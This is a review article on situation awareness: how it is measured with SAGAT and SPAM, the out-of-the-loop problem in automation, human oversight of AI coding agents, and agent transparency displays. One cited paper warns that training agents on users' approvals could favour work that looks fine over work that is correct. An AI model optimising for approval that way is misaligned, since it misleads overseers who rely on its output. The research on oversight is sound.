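# Situation awareness, agent transparency and the out-of-the-loop problem in human–AI teams

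## What situation awareness is and how it is measured

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation. A pilot has it if she knows where the aircraft is, what the weather ahead means for the flight, and where she will be in ten minutes. According to *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002), the idea comes from flight instructors, who had long said that a successful pilot "has the big picture", and in the 1990s specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tried to turn the saying into a psychological concept. Researchers have since applied it to air traffic control, anaesthesia, driving, nuclear control rooms and ship navigation. Much of the interest is in people who supervise machines. Automation can reduce their SA, but they need it to notice that the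 machine has failed and to take over. People who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are in a similar position.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

The American engineer Mica Endsley published the most widely cited definition of situation awareness (SA) in 1995, although critics dispute the concept itself. In her definition, SA has three parts: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state a little later.

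A navigator is on the bridge of a cargo ship at night while an automatic collision-avoidance system steers. Another ship appears on the radar, 6 nautical miles away on the starboard side, and the gap is closing at 30 knots (nautical miles per hour). If neither ship turns, they will meet in 6/30 of an hour, or 12 minutes.

Perception means picking up the separate facts: the other ship's range, its bearing, the closing speed, and the list of ships that the system is tracking. Comprehension means understanding what those facts mean together. The range is falling while the bearing stays the same, so the ships are on a collision course. The other ship is crossing from starboard, so the navigator's own ship has to give way. The other ship is missing from the system's list, so the system has not detected the danger. Projection means predicting what will happen next. In 4 minutes the ships will be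 4 miles apart, and the system will still be holding its course. Haffaci (2021), in a study of marine pilots, notes that a ship can take up to 30 minutes to stop completely. With 12 minutes left, a navigator who knows this will probably rule out stopping and prepare to turn.

A person can manage one of these and fail at the next. The navigator may see the ship but wrongly think it will pass clear, or may recognise the collision course but badly overestimate the time left.

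Endsley limited the concept in two ways. First, SA covers only what changes. In work on air traffic controllers, Endsley and a colleague counted the current positions of aircraft as part of SA but left out the number of airports in the sector, which a controller already knows. On the ship, the present range belongs to SA, while the stopping distance belongs to the navigator's mental model, a lasting understanding of how ships and their equipment work. Second, Endsley separated SA from the activity of acquiring it. The navigator's knowledge of the other ship counts as SA whether it came from radar or from looking through the window. Other researchers think that the activity should count as well, but the separation has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can test knowledge with questions.

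### From goals to action: the 1995 model

Endsley's model of how people reach SA starts with their goals, which direct their attention. For example, a navigator looks at speed and route when worried about the timetable, but at the radar when worried about traffic. Attention is limited, so nobody may be watching the screen during a long radio call. What people notice can also change their goals, as when an alarm or a bright new echo draws the navigator's attention and makes a different goal the priority.

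Whatever the navigator attends to enters working memory, where people can hold and combine a small amount of information for a short time. A novice relies mostly on working memory to hold range, speed and bearing while working out what they imply, and soon exceeds its capacity. An expert can get around this limit with a mental model. For example, an expert who has often seen a steady bearing with a falling range recognizes the pattern and recalls what it means and what is likely to happen next, often along with a suitable action, even if some of the information is missing.

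Expectations affect what people see and how they interpret it. A navigator who expects the system to avoid every ship on the radar may glance at the screen, see another ship, and assume that a turn is coming. Skills that have become automatic through practice require less attention, but Endsley warned that they can make people prone to miss something new.

SA then informs a decision, which leads to an action. The action changes the situation, so the person has to take it in again. Endsley kept these stages separate because each can go wrong on its own, which means good SA can still be followed by a bad result. Our navigator may understand everything about the approaching ship and still turn the wrong way because of poor training, wait too long because the company discourages crews from overriding the system, or choose the right turn but enter the wrong heading.

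An operator can also perform well with poor SA. If the navigator never noticed the other ship but its crew turned away in time, the outcome would be fine, but we could not infer the navigator's awareness from it. Uhlarik and Comerford object to treating competent performance as a sign of SA, since the automation may be doing the work or the operator may have been lucky. In Endsley's theory, better SA makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it.

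At a 1995 conference, whose proceedings Garland and Endsley edited as *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, Richard Pew distinguished ideal, attainable and actual SA. Ideal SA matches the real situation perfectly, attainable SA is the best that a perfect observer could do with the information available, and actual SA is what the person has. Charles Billings, commenting on the conference, argued that if experts regularly fall short of attainable SA, the fault lies in their training or in how the equipment presents information. If attainable SA falls well short of the ideal, he added, the operator often cannot get the information at all, sometimes because a designer left it out. If the collision-avoidance system had not provided a list of the ships it was tracking, for example, even a vigilant navigator could not have known that one was missing.

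### SAGAT

Endsley also developed the best-known test of SA, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Before the experiment, researchers interview experienced operators about their goals, break those goals down into the decisions each one requires, and list what a person has to perceive, comprehend and project in order to decide well. They write the test questions from this list. Sharma, Nazir and Ernstsen (2019) did this analysis for ship navigation by interviewing seven experienced navigators.

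Participants then do their normal work in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment participants cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about the situation at the time of the freeze, then resumes the simulation. The experimenter scores each answer against the true state recorded by the simulator, or against the judgement of experts who have full information about the situation.

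The details of the procedure affect the results. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, recommends at least two or three freezes per scenario, each lasting no more than two minutes. It recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze and leaving three to six minutes between freezes. It also recommends roughly 10 to 15 questions per freeze and several practice runs beforehand, and advises against adding up scores across perception, comprehension and projection.

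To see why, suppose the experimenter freezes the simulation when the other ship is 6 miles away, and the navigator answers nine questions as follows.

| Tests | Question | True state | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How far away is the other ship? | 6 miles | 6 miles | Yes |
| Perception | How fast is the gap closing? | 30 knots | 30 knots | Yes |
| Perception | On which side is the other ship? | Starboard | Starboard | Yes |
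| Comprehension | Are the ships on a collision course? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehension | Which ship has to give way? | Own ship | Own ship | Yes |
| Comprehension | Has the system registered the danger? | No | Yes | No |
| Projection | If neither ship turns, how far apart will they be in 4 minutes? | 4 miles | 5 miles | No |
| Projection | If neither ship turns, when will they meet? | In 12 minutes | In 20 minutes | No |
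| Projection | What will the system do in the next 4 minutes? | Hold course | Turn to starboard | No |

The navigator scores 3 out of 3 on perception, 2 out of 3 on comprehension and 0 out of 3 on projection, for a total of 5 out of 9 (56%). A colleague who misread the radar but reasoned well from the wrong numbers might get the same total, but would need different help, perhaps a clearer radar display. The navigator read the display correctly, and needs to know what the system is about to do and how much time is left.

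### Self-rating and SPAM

Asking people how aware they were is much easier. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, the most common self-rating method, participants rate their own SA on a numbered scale after the task. However, people cannot report what they do not know they missed. The navigator in the example read every number correctly and felt sure that the system was about to turn, so would probably give a high rating. In a 2020 review, Endsley found that most studies comparing the technique with question-based tests reported no significant correlation. Self-ratings correlate more closely with confidence and workload, and participants tend to adjust them to how the task turned out. Researchers can still use them to study whether people's confidence is justified.

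The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) also asks operators questions, but without freezing the task. The displays stay on, and the experimenter asks one question at a time, which the operator can postpone until a quiet moment. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. This suits a broader view of awareness, in which knowing exactly where to find the range is about as good as remembering it. A navigator who has lost track of the situation has to search for the answer, which takes longer than recalling it or glancing once at the radar.

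### Does SAGAT test memory, and does it interrupt the work?

One criticism of SAGAT is that, because it blanks the displays, it measures how well people remember a screen. Another, which Nadine Sarter and David Woods made in 1995, is that stopping a simulation to ask questions may disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure, because the questions prompt people to recall certain things and treat them as important. For example, a navigator who has just had to say when the ships will meet is likely to pay attention to the time once the simulation resumes.

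In two studies reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley found that SAGAT's interruptions were not intrusive. Endsley's later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), compares SAGAT with SPAM. Endsley found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which one would expect to see if SAGAT were mainly a memory test. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, whereas 6 of 15 studies found such an effect for SPAM. SPAM gives operators a second task because they must answer questions while they work. Endsley also pointed out that SPAM scores correlate with workload, and that operators who can postpone a question will tend to answer it when they are least busy.

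SAGAT was also more sensitive than SPAM, meaning that it more often detected differences researchers had reason to expect, such as those between two displays. SAGAT detected such differences in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

These results show little sign that freezes harm performance, which answers part of the case against SAGAT. But a question could still change what a person attends to without making performance worse, and this has been studied much less. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised Endsley for treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, which is risky when samples are small. They added that the sensitivity scores rest on a lenient rule, under which one significant difference in a study is enough.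 *Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but acknowledges that all its evidence for the method's validity comes from reviews by SAGAT's developer.

### How well SA scores predict performance

If the theory is right, people with higher SA scores should generally perform better. Researchers measure this relationship with a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that is associated with variation in SA.

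In a meta-analysis first published online in 2019, Endsley reported average correlations with performance of .46 for SAGAT and .41 for SPAM, which are close to large by the usual standards of psychology. However, Endsley averaged only the correlations that were positive and statistically significant or nearly significant. Endsley argued that not every aspect of SA is relevant to every measure of performance, so a study should count as support if any SA score predicted any performance score.

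The premise is sensible, since a navigator's knowledge of the weather need not predict how promptly the ship turns. But the procedure uses the results to decide which correlations were relevant, and Bakdash and colleagues calculated the effect of doing so. The papers had a median of 24 participants. With so few, a correlation has to reach about .34 to pass the one-tailed test that Endsley used, and about .27 to count as nearly significant, so weaker correlations are excluded and the average has to be high. Counting a paper as a success if it contains at least one significant correlation causes a similar problem. If the true correlation is .29, a single test with 24 people has a 41% chance of detecting it. The typical paper reported three correlations, so the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

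The critics used all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of Endsley's papers. Just over half were not statistically significant. Including them lowered the average correlation from .46 to .29, and the share of variation in performance associated with SA from about 21% to about 8%. Even .29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers omitted figures for another 139 correlations that were tested, usually because those correlations were not significant.

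Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) searched more widely and found much the same. Their paper, *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, collected 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The average was .26, and they put the plausible range for a single correlation at −.15 to .60. SA scores therefore predict performance well in some settings, and in others hardly at all or slightly in the wrong direction. The most recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), drew on 87 studies and found a moderate positive association. A correlation near .3 counts as moderate by the usual convention, so this result does not support the higher figure.

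Bakdash and colleagues conclude that the major theories of SA may need revising, but a weak correlation between awareness and outcome has other possible explanations. Endsley's own model would lead us to expect one, since decisions, skill and luck all come between the two. Imprecise measurement also weakens correlations, and the little evidence on SAGAT's reliability is mixed. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from .37 to .72, when researchers usually want at least .70. But because Endsley's model can explain both weak and strong correlations, it is hard to test with them.

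If a new display raises SAGAT scores, people know more about the situation, which is useful for a designer to know. The designer has to measure separately whether they will also act in time, for example by turning a ship.

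## Why people lose track of work that a machine does

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people supervising automation are less able to notice when it fails and take over. The "loop" is the cycle of watching a process, deciding what it needs, acting, and watching the result. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides the problem into two tasks, detecting that the system has failed and working out what state everything is in. Both take time, which leaves less time to act.

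In the example of the approaching ship, the navigator has 12 minutes before the ships meet. Suppose the navigator's ship needs 5 minutes to get out of danger after the order to turn. The invented times below show how the navigator can use up the 12 minutes.

| Event | Navigator is steering | Navigator is supervising the system |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the other ship | Minute 1 (5.5 miles apart) | Minute 4 (4 miles apart) |
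| Understands the danger | Minute 2 (5 miles apart) | Minute 7 (2.5 miles apart) |
| Orders the turn | Minute 3 (4.5 miles apart) | Minute 8 (2 miles apart) |
| Time left | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |

Both navigators make the right decision, but the one who was supervising makes it a minute too late. That navigator notices the ship three minutes later than the other, then needs two extra minutes to work out whether the system has detected it and which ship has to give way. An alarm could remove the three-minute delay but would do less to reduce the other two minutes, because the navigator would still have to work out what was going on.

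### Lost skill, poor monitoring, missing feedback and passive processing

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can contribute to the same accident. One is lost skill, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people lose the practice they need for the cases it cannot handle. A navigator who has not steered by hand for years may fully understand the danger and still turn badly.

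Other explanations concern monitoring. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish failing vigilance from complacency. Vigilance fails when people miss a critical event after monitoring something for a long time. Complacency is excessive trust, usually in a machine that has long worked well, though some critics say the word only relabels the failure. A tired navigator may stare at the radar and miss a new echo, while a complacent one may not look. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off and relied on a warning system that failed to sound.

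Automation can also change the feedback people get. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine while the autopilot compensated. The pilot did not know about the power loss until the autopilot could no longer do so, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side.

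Finally, people may take in information differently when they only have to agree or disagree with what a machine does. Someone who plans a turn has to work out where the other ship is going, but someone watching the system turn can see the same radar picture without doing so. Human factors researchers call this a shift from active to passive processing.

### The 1995 experiment

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, and examined what happened when it failed. Low SA was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much SA people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss.

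SA tests can help to distinguish passive watching from poor monitoring. Someone who has stopped watching should do badly on questions about perception, while someone who watches passively might get those right but fail on comprehension and projection, like the navigator who read every number on the radar correctly and still thought the system was about to turn. However, the link between low SA and slow decisions does not prove that one caused the other. People who hand over control also get less practice at making the decisions, which could slow them down regardless of how much they know about the situation.

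### Does it help to share the work?

If passivity is the main cause, an obvious remedy is for designers to leave people part of the work by choosing an intermediate level of automation. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) uses "level of automation" for the way designers divide the parts of a task between person and machine. Endsley and Kaber defined ten levels by dividing four functions between the two. Five of those levels are below.

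| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting an option | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

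Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels with 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen, and the students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them arrive. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation handed control to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the student took a SAGAT test three times.

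Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that while the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at low levels of automation such as batch processing, where they chose what to do and the computer did it. But when the automation failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. Situation awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the computer selected the option. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

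The passivity explanation does not easily account for this result, because selecting an option is an active mental task, yet people knew more about the situation when the computer did it for them. Perhaps selecting took attention away from the boxes. The effect on recovery suggests that practice at carrying out a task matters, as well as awareness of it. The students had their SA tests and automation failures in separate trials, so the experiment does not show directly whether those who knew more at a given moment recovered faster.

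Automation at the same level can affect people in different ways. Automating steering and automating speed count as the same level, but in the simulator study *Control task substitution in semiautomated driving*, they had substantially different effects on how much drivers attended to the road.

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated, then compared those ranks with the results using Kendall's tau, a correlation based only on rank order. The average correlation was .51 for performance in normal operation, −.34 for performance when people had to resume the work by hand, and −.29 for SA. More automation therefore tended to improve performance while it worked, but it also tended to lower SA and make people perform worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because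 a taller tree has farther to fall.

Of the 11 experiments that measured SA, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two, both by Endsley and Kaber, found that it rose. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost SA, which makes the average less useful for testing whether lost SA causes errors.

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger is greatest when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −.90. Only two of the six measured how well people resumed the work by hand, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 1999 experiment, in which SA improved when the computer did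 the choosing. They did not recommend a medium level of automation as best, because each increase seemed to bring some benefit and some risk.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off in complex work settings and did not find it. Their result matters because 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the effect, but three experiments are too few to settle the question. An experienced operator may know ways of keeping track of a plant that a student cannot learn in a short practice session.

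### The automation conundrum

When a machine gets better at its part of the work, people have less reason to watch it, even if the division of work stays the same. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the result the automation conundrum. As more of a system is automated, and as the automation becomes more reliable and handles more conditions, the people overseeing it have lower SA and are less likely to be able to take over.

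Endsley's human-autonomy system oversight model combines the proposed causes. People come to trust reliable automation, so they turn their attention elsewhere. Higher levels of automation also make people less engaged with the task. Both effects reduce SA and therefore people's ability to step in. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, recommends making the automation's state and limits easy to see. In the model, designers can also change the level of automation as needs change, or let people give broader instructions. For example, a navigator could tell the system to pass behind another ship instead of setting each heading.

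Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can be safer overall. Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails on 10 of every 1,000 voyages, navigators miss 10% of the failures, and every missed failure causes an accident. There is then 1 accident per 1,000 voyages. If a better system fails on only 1 of every 1,000 voyages but navigators miss half of its failures, there are 0.5 accidents. Even if they missed every failure, there would be no more accidents than before. But if the new system only halves the failures, from 10 to 5, navigators have to catch at least 80% of them for it to be as safe as the old one.

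Real cases are harder to calculate because the failures that remain may be the most difficult to notice or the most harmful. According to *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Strauch reviewed incidents, mainly from aviation, and found that Bainbridge's ironies were as valid as ever, but that safety had generally improved as people learned to deal with them.

Endsley compared automated cars with human drivers. In 2017, Waymo's test cars in California drove an average of 5,596 miles between disengagements, when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. American drivers averaged 491,641 miles per crash in 2015. Many disengagements would not have ended in a crash, but if all of them would have, the people in the cars would have needed to prevent about 99% of those crashes to match the American drivers' average.

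### Overseeing AI agents

A programmer who gives a task to an AI agent has to decide whether to accept work that the agent planned and carried out. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee such work. The developers set limits before starting the agent, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed its code afterwards. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so practices elsewhere may differ. The interviews suggest that overseers can stay involved by helping to plan, but the study did not measure how many mistakes this catches.

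In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured whether 36 participants detected a coding agent's mistakes. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that failed the supplied checks, and in two it made a mistake that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

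One of the silent mistakes was in a billing program, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. But if the user entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the program would give a balance of $50 instead of zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent mistakes. In 65 of them, participants did more than run the required checks, such as trying another example or asking the agent to look over its code. They produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of the 71 tasks (39%).

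Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the mistake. They left it in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Feedback on their results halfway through did not noticeably make their confidence more accurate, although they fixed 51% of the silent mistakes in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't, and a larger share of that time was away from the keyboard. They may have been reading or thinking, which a count of clicks and keystrokes would not record.

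Most participants were busy, so these results count against a simple version of the passivity explanation, in which people miss failures because they have nothing to do. A better version would say that participants were active at the keyboard but passive in their reasoning, because they did not ask what might be wrong with this particular program. That version fits the results, but it would be true by definition unless active reasoning is defined independently of whether the person found the mistake.

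Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure SA, so their experiment cannot show that participants lost it. The experiment also had no comparison group who wrote the code themselves, so it cannot show whether using the agent made people worse at finding mistakes. Endsley's concept of SA fits finished code less well than a moving ship, because the code does not change while someone reviews it. Instead of losing SA, the participants may have lacked a good mental model of the program. However, the five cases in which people saw the evidence but missed its meaning resemble a failure of comprehension.

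The results also gave some support to complacency as an explanation. Participants fixed a silent mistake in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one correct task in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, but the second group had only six people. Detection rates also varied between tasks, from 8% to 75%.

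### Can overseers stay able to do the job?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to overseeing AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who keep approving an agent's work get less practice at judging it and pay less attention over time. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is right.

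Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent mistakes, but those who rated themselves as better Python programmers fixed more. This suggests that skill at the underlying work helps more than familiarity with agents, although the sample was small.

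Another objection is that better explanations of what the agent is doing will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but doubt that they would be enough for someone who is tired or lacks the skill to judge them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for different causes. People would regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills, and would take breaks and rotate between tasks to stay vigilant. To make people think more actively, the interface could ask them to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or require them to verify an important action before the agent takes it. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

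One suggestion is to plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. An employer could misuse the results to judge staff, and people might learn to look only for the planted errors. But canaries would give an estimate of how many mistakes an overseer misses. An organisation needs that estimate to judge whether a more reliable agent makes up for a less watchful person.

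## What an AI agent should show its operator, and whether it helps

One proposed remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem is to have the machine display more about what it is doing and why. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The paper's SAT model, developed for the US Army, lists the information such an interface should show.

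### The SAT model

The model draws on three earlier ideas. It starts from what a person needs to know, an approach based on Endsley's theory of SA. The belief–desire–intention framework, which programmers use to design software agents, describes an agent by its information, its goals and the plan it has chosen. John Lee's work on trust added the automation's purpose (what it is for), process (whether its method suits the task) and performance (how reliably it works).

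Suppose that the ship's collision-avoidance system has detected the other ship and proposes a turn. An invented display might contain the following.

| SAT level | Type of information | Display for the proposed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Goals, current state and proposed actions | Tracking one ship to starboard. Turn 40° to starboard in 1 minute and pass behind it. |
| Level 2 | Reasons and constraints | Own ship has to give way. Shallow water rules out a turn to port. |
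| Level 3 | Predicted outcomes and uncertainty | Closest distance 1.2 miles, or less if the other ship changes course. |

Each level could help the navigator catch a different mistake. Level 1 would show that the system had missed a second ship. Level 2 might show that the system was using an old chart of the shallow water. Level 3 would show that the plan depends on the other ship holding its course, which matters if that ship's crew has just said over the radio that they are about to turn.

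The SAT levels correspond loosely to perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe the information on a display rather than a person's knowledge. In Endsley's theory, people need to perceive the other ship before they can comprehend the danger, whereas a designer can leave out a SAT level. Chen and colleagues point out that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. Showing a prediction on the screen also does not guarantee projection, since the navigator may not read it.

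Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended the model to cover information passing in both directions between person and agent. The display would also show what the agent has recorded about the person's tasks and who is responsible for what, and the person could correct the agent's goals, reasons or predictions. For example, the navigator could enter the other ship's intended turn, and the system would work out a new plan. In the experiments they reviewed, information went mostly one way, so those experiments do not test the extension.

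Endsley (2023) separated transparency from explainability. Transparency shows what a system is doing now and what it will do next, so it supports SA. Explainability mostly covers why the system did something in the past, and helps people build a mental model of it. A navigator needs transparency when deciding whether to approve a turn, and an explanation when wondering after the watch why the system always turns so early. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by content instead of time. They count the system's perceptions and current actions as transparency, and the objectives behind its actions as explainability. By their definition, the reasons at SAT Level 2 are explanations, even if the navigator reads them before the turn.

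### Calibrated trust

Chen and colleagues want a transparent display to help people calibrate their trust, so that it matches how reliable the agent is in the case at hand, rather than simply trust the agent more. Such a display should therefore lower people's trust in an agent that is often wrong.

They classify an operator's decisions by whether the agent was right and what the operator did. The table applies their categories to two imaginary operators who each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct.

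| Recommendation | Operator's response | Category | Operator who accepts everything | Operator who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Proper use | 90 | 85 |
| Correct | Overrides | Disuse | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects it | Proper disuse | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Overrides but makes another mistake | Error | 0 | 1 |
| | | **Right outcomes** | **90** | **93** |

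The operator who checks accepts fewer recommendations and gets three more right outcomes. If they overrode nine correct recommendations instead of five, their total would fall to 81 + 8 = 89 right outcomes, and the advantage would disappear. Checking also helps less as the agent improves. If 99 of the 100 recommendations were correct, checking could add at most one right outcome.

Every mistake counts equally in the totals, but mistakes are rarely equally bad. Overriding a good turn might delay a ship by a few minutes, whereas accepting a bad one could cause a collision. Checking can therefore make sense even if it lowers the number of right outcomes.

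An experiment on transparency has to include some wrong recommendations. If the agent is always right, a display that makes people accept every recommendation will look like a success.

### Experiments with recommendations

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with 60 participants. Each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was.

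| Average result | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating (from 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When RoboLeader gave reasons, participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations and did not reject significantly more correct ones. The reasons probably helped because participants could check them against a commander's messages about whether there was really any activity along the route. Someone who knew why RoboLeader recommended avoiding a road could tell when the reason no longer applied.

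Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous, because a message such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour" does not make clear what participants should do about an hour-old report. People in this group accepted more of RoboLeader's mistakes than those who saw only the reason, yet rated their trust in it higher, so a designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong display.

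SA scores would not have helped the designer much either. The group that saw the age of the information scored higher on perception questions than the group that saw only the reason, but was worse at spotting bad advice.

When participants in a second experiment also received information about the alternative route, giving them reasons had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. This fits the idea that a reason is most useful when it gives operators information they lack, although people's tendency to rely on automation also affected the results.

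Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe two experiments from the IMPACT project, in which an agent suggested plans for using several unmanned vehicles to defend a base. In the first, students made the best decisions when the display covered all three SAT levels, including uncertainty. They were better at accepting good plans and at rejecting bad ones, and did not take longer or report a higher workload. The second experiment separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Students again did best with the most information, but they took longer to respond.

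### Experiments with monitoring

Results are less consistent when people only watch an agent. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated robot vehicle that accompanies soldiers. One group saw the state of the robot's battery and other resources. Another also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the robot, and a third saw predicted resources and uncertainty as well. On the four questions that compared all three groups, the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall test found some difference between the groups, but follow-up tests did not link it to any particular question. The study's summary reports no significant differences in situation awareness.

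That comparison excluded questions about why the robot's resources had fallen. The group with the simplest display scored 31% on those questions, compared with 86% and 79% for the other groups, but Boyce and colleagues judged this comparison unfair because the simplest display did not show the hazards that caused the fall. An experiment can easily favour transparency in this way, since people will know more about something if only their display shows it. A harder test is whether they also understand the rest of the situation better, or make better decisions.

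A later experiment with the same robot gave each participant four displays in turn. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants understood the robot's reasoning and projected its future state better when the display included predictions. Their perception and workload did not change. The effects were modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores, and adding information about uncertainty did not improve scores further. Such information helped in the IMPACT experiment, where people had to choose a plan. It may be more useful to people making a decision than to people who are only watching.

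### Professional operators

Most of this evidence comes from students. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that 12 used participants who were not experts in the work. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, with mixed results. Only two found that transparency increased workload. The reviewers concluded that transparency was promising when people respond to an agent's proposals, or supervise it and can step in.

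Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Their paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reports that transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, some of the new information in those experiments appeared next to the component on the screen, and operators responded faster to faults. In a third experiment, an agent ran procedures for the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer abnormal changes in the plant. Perhaps the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. But the experiment changed both the type of automation and where the information appeared, so it cannot show which change was responsible.

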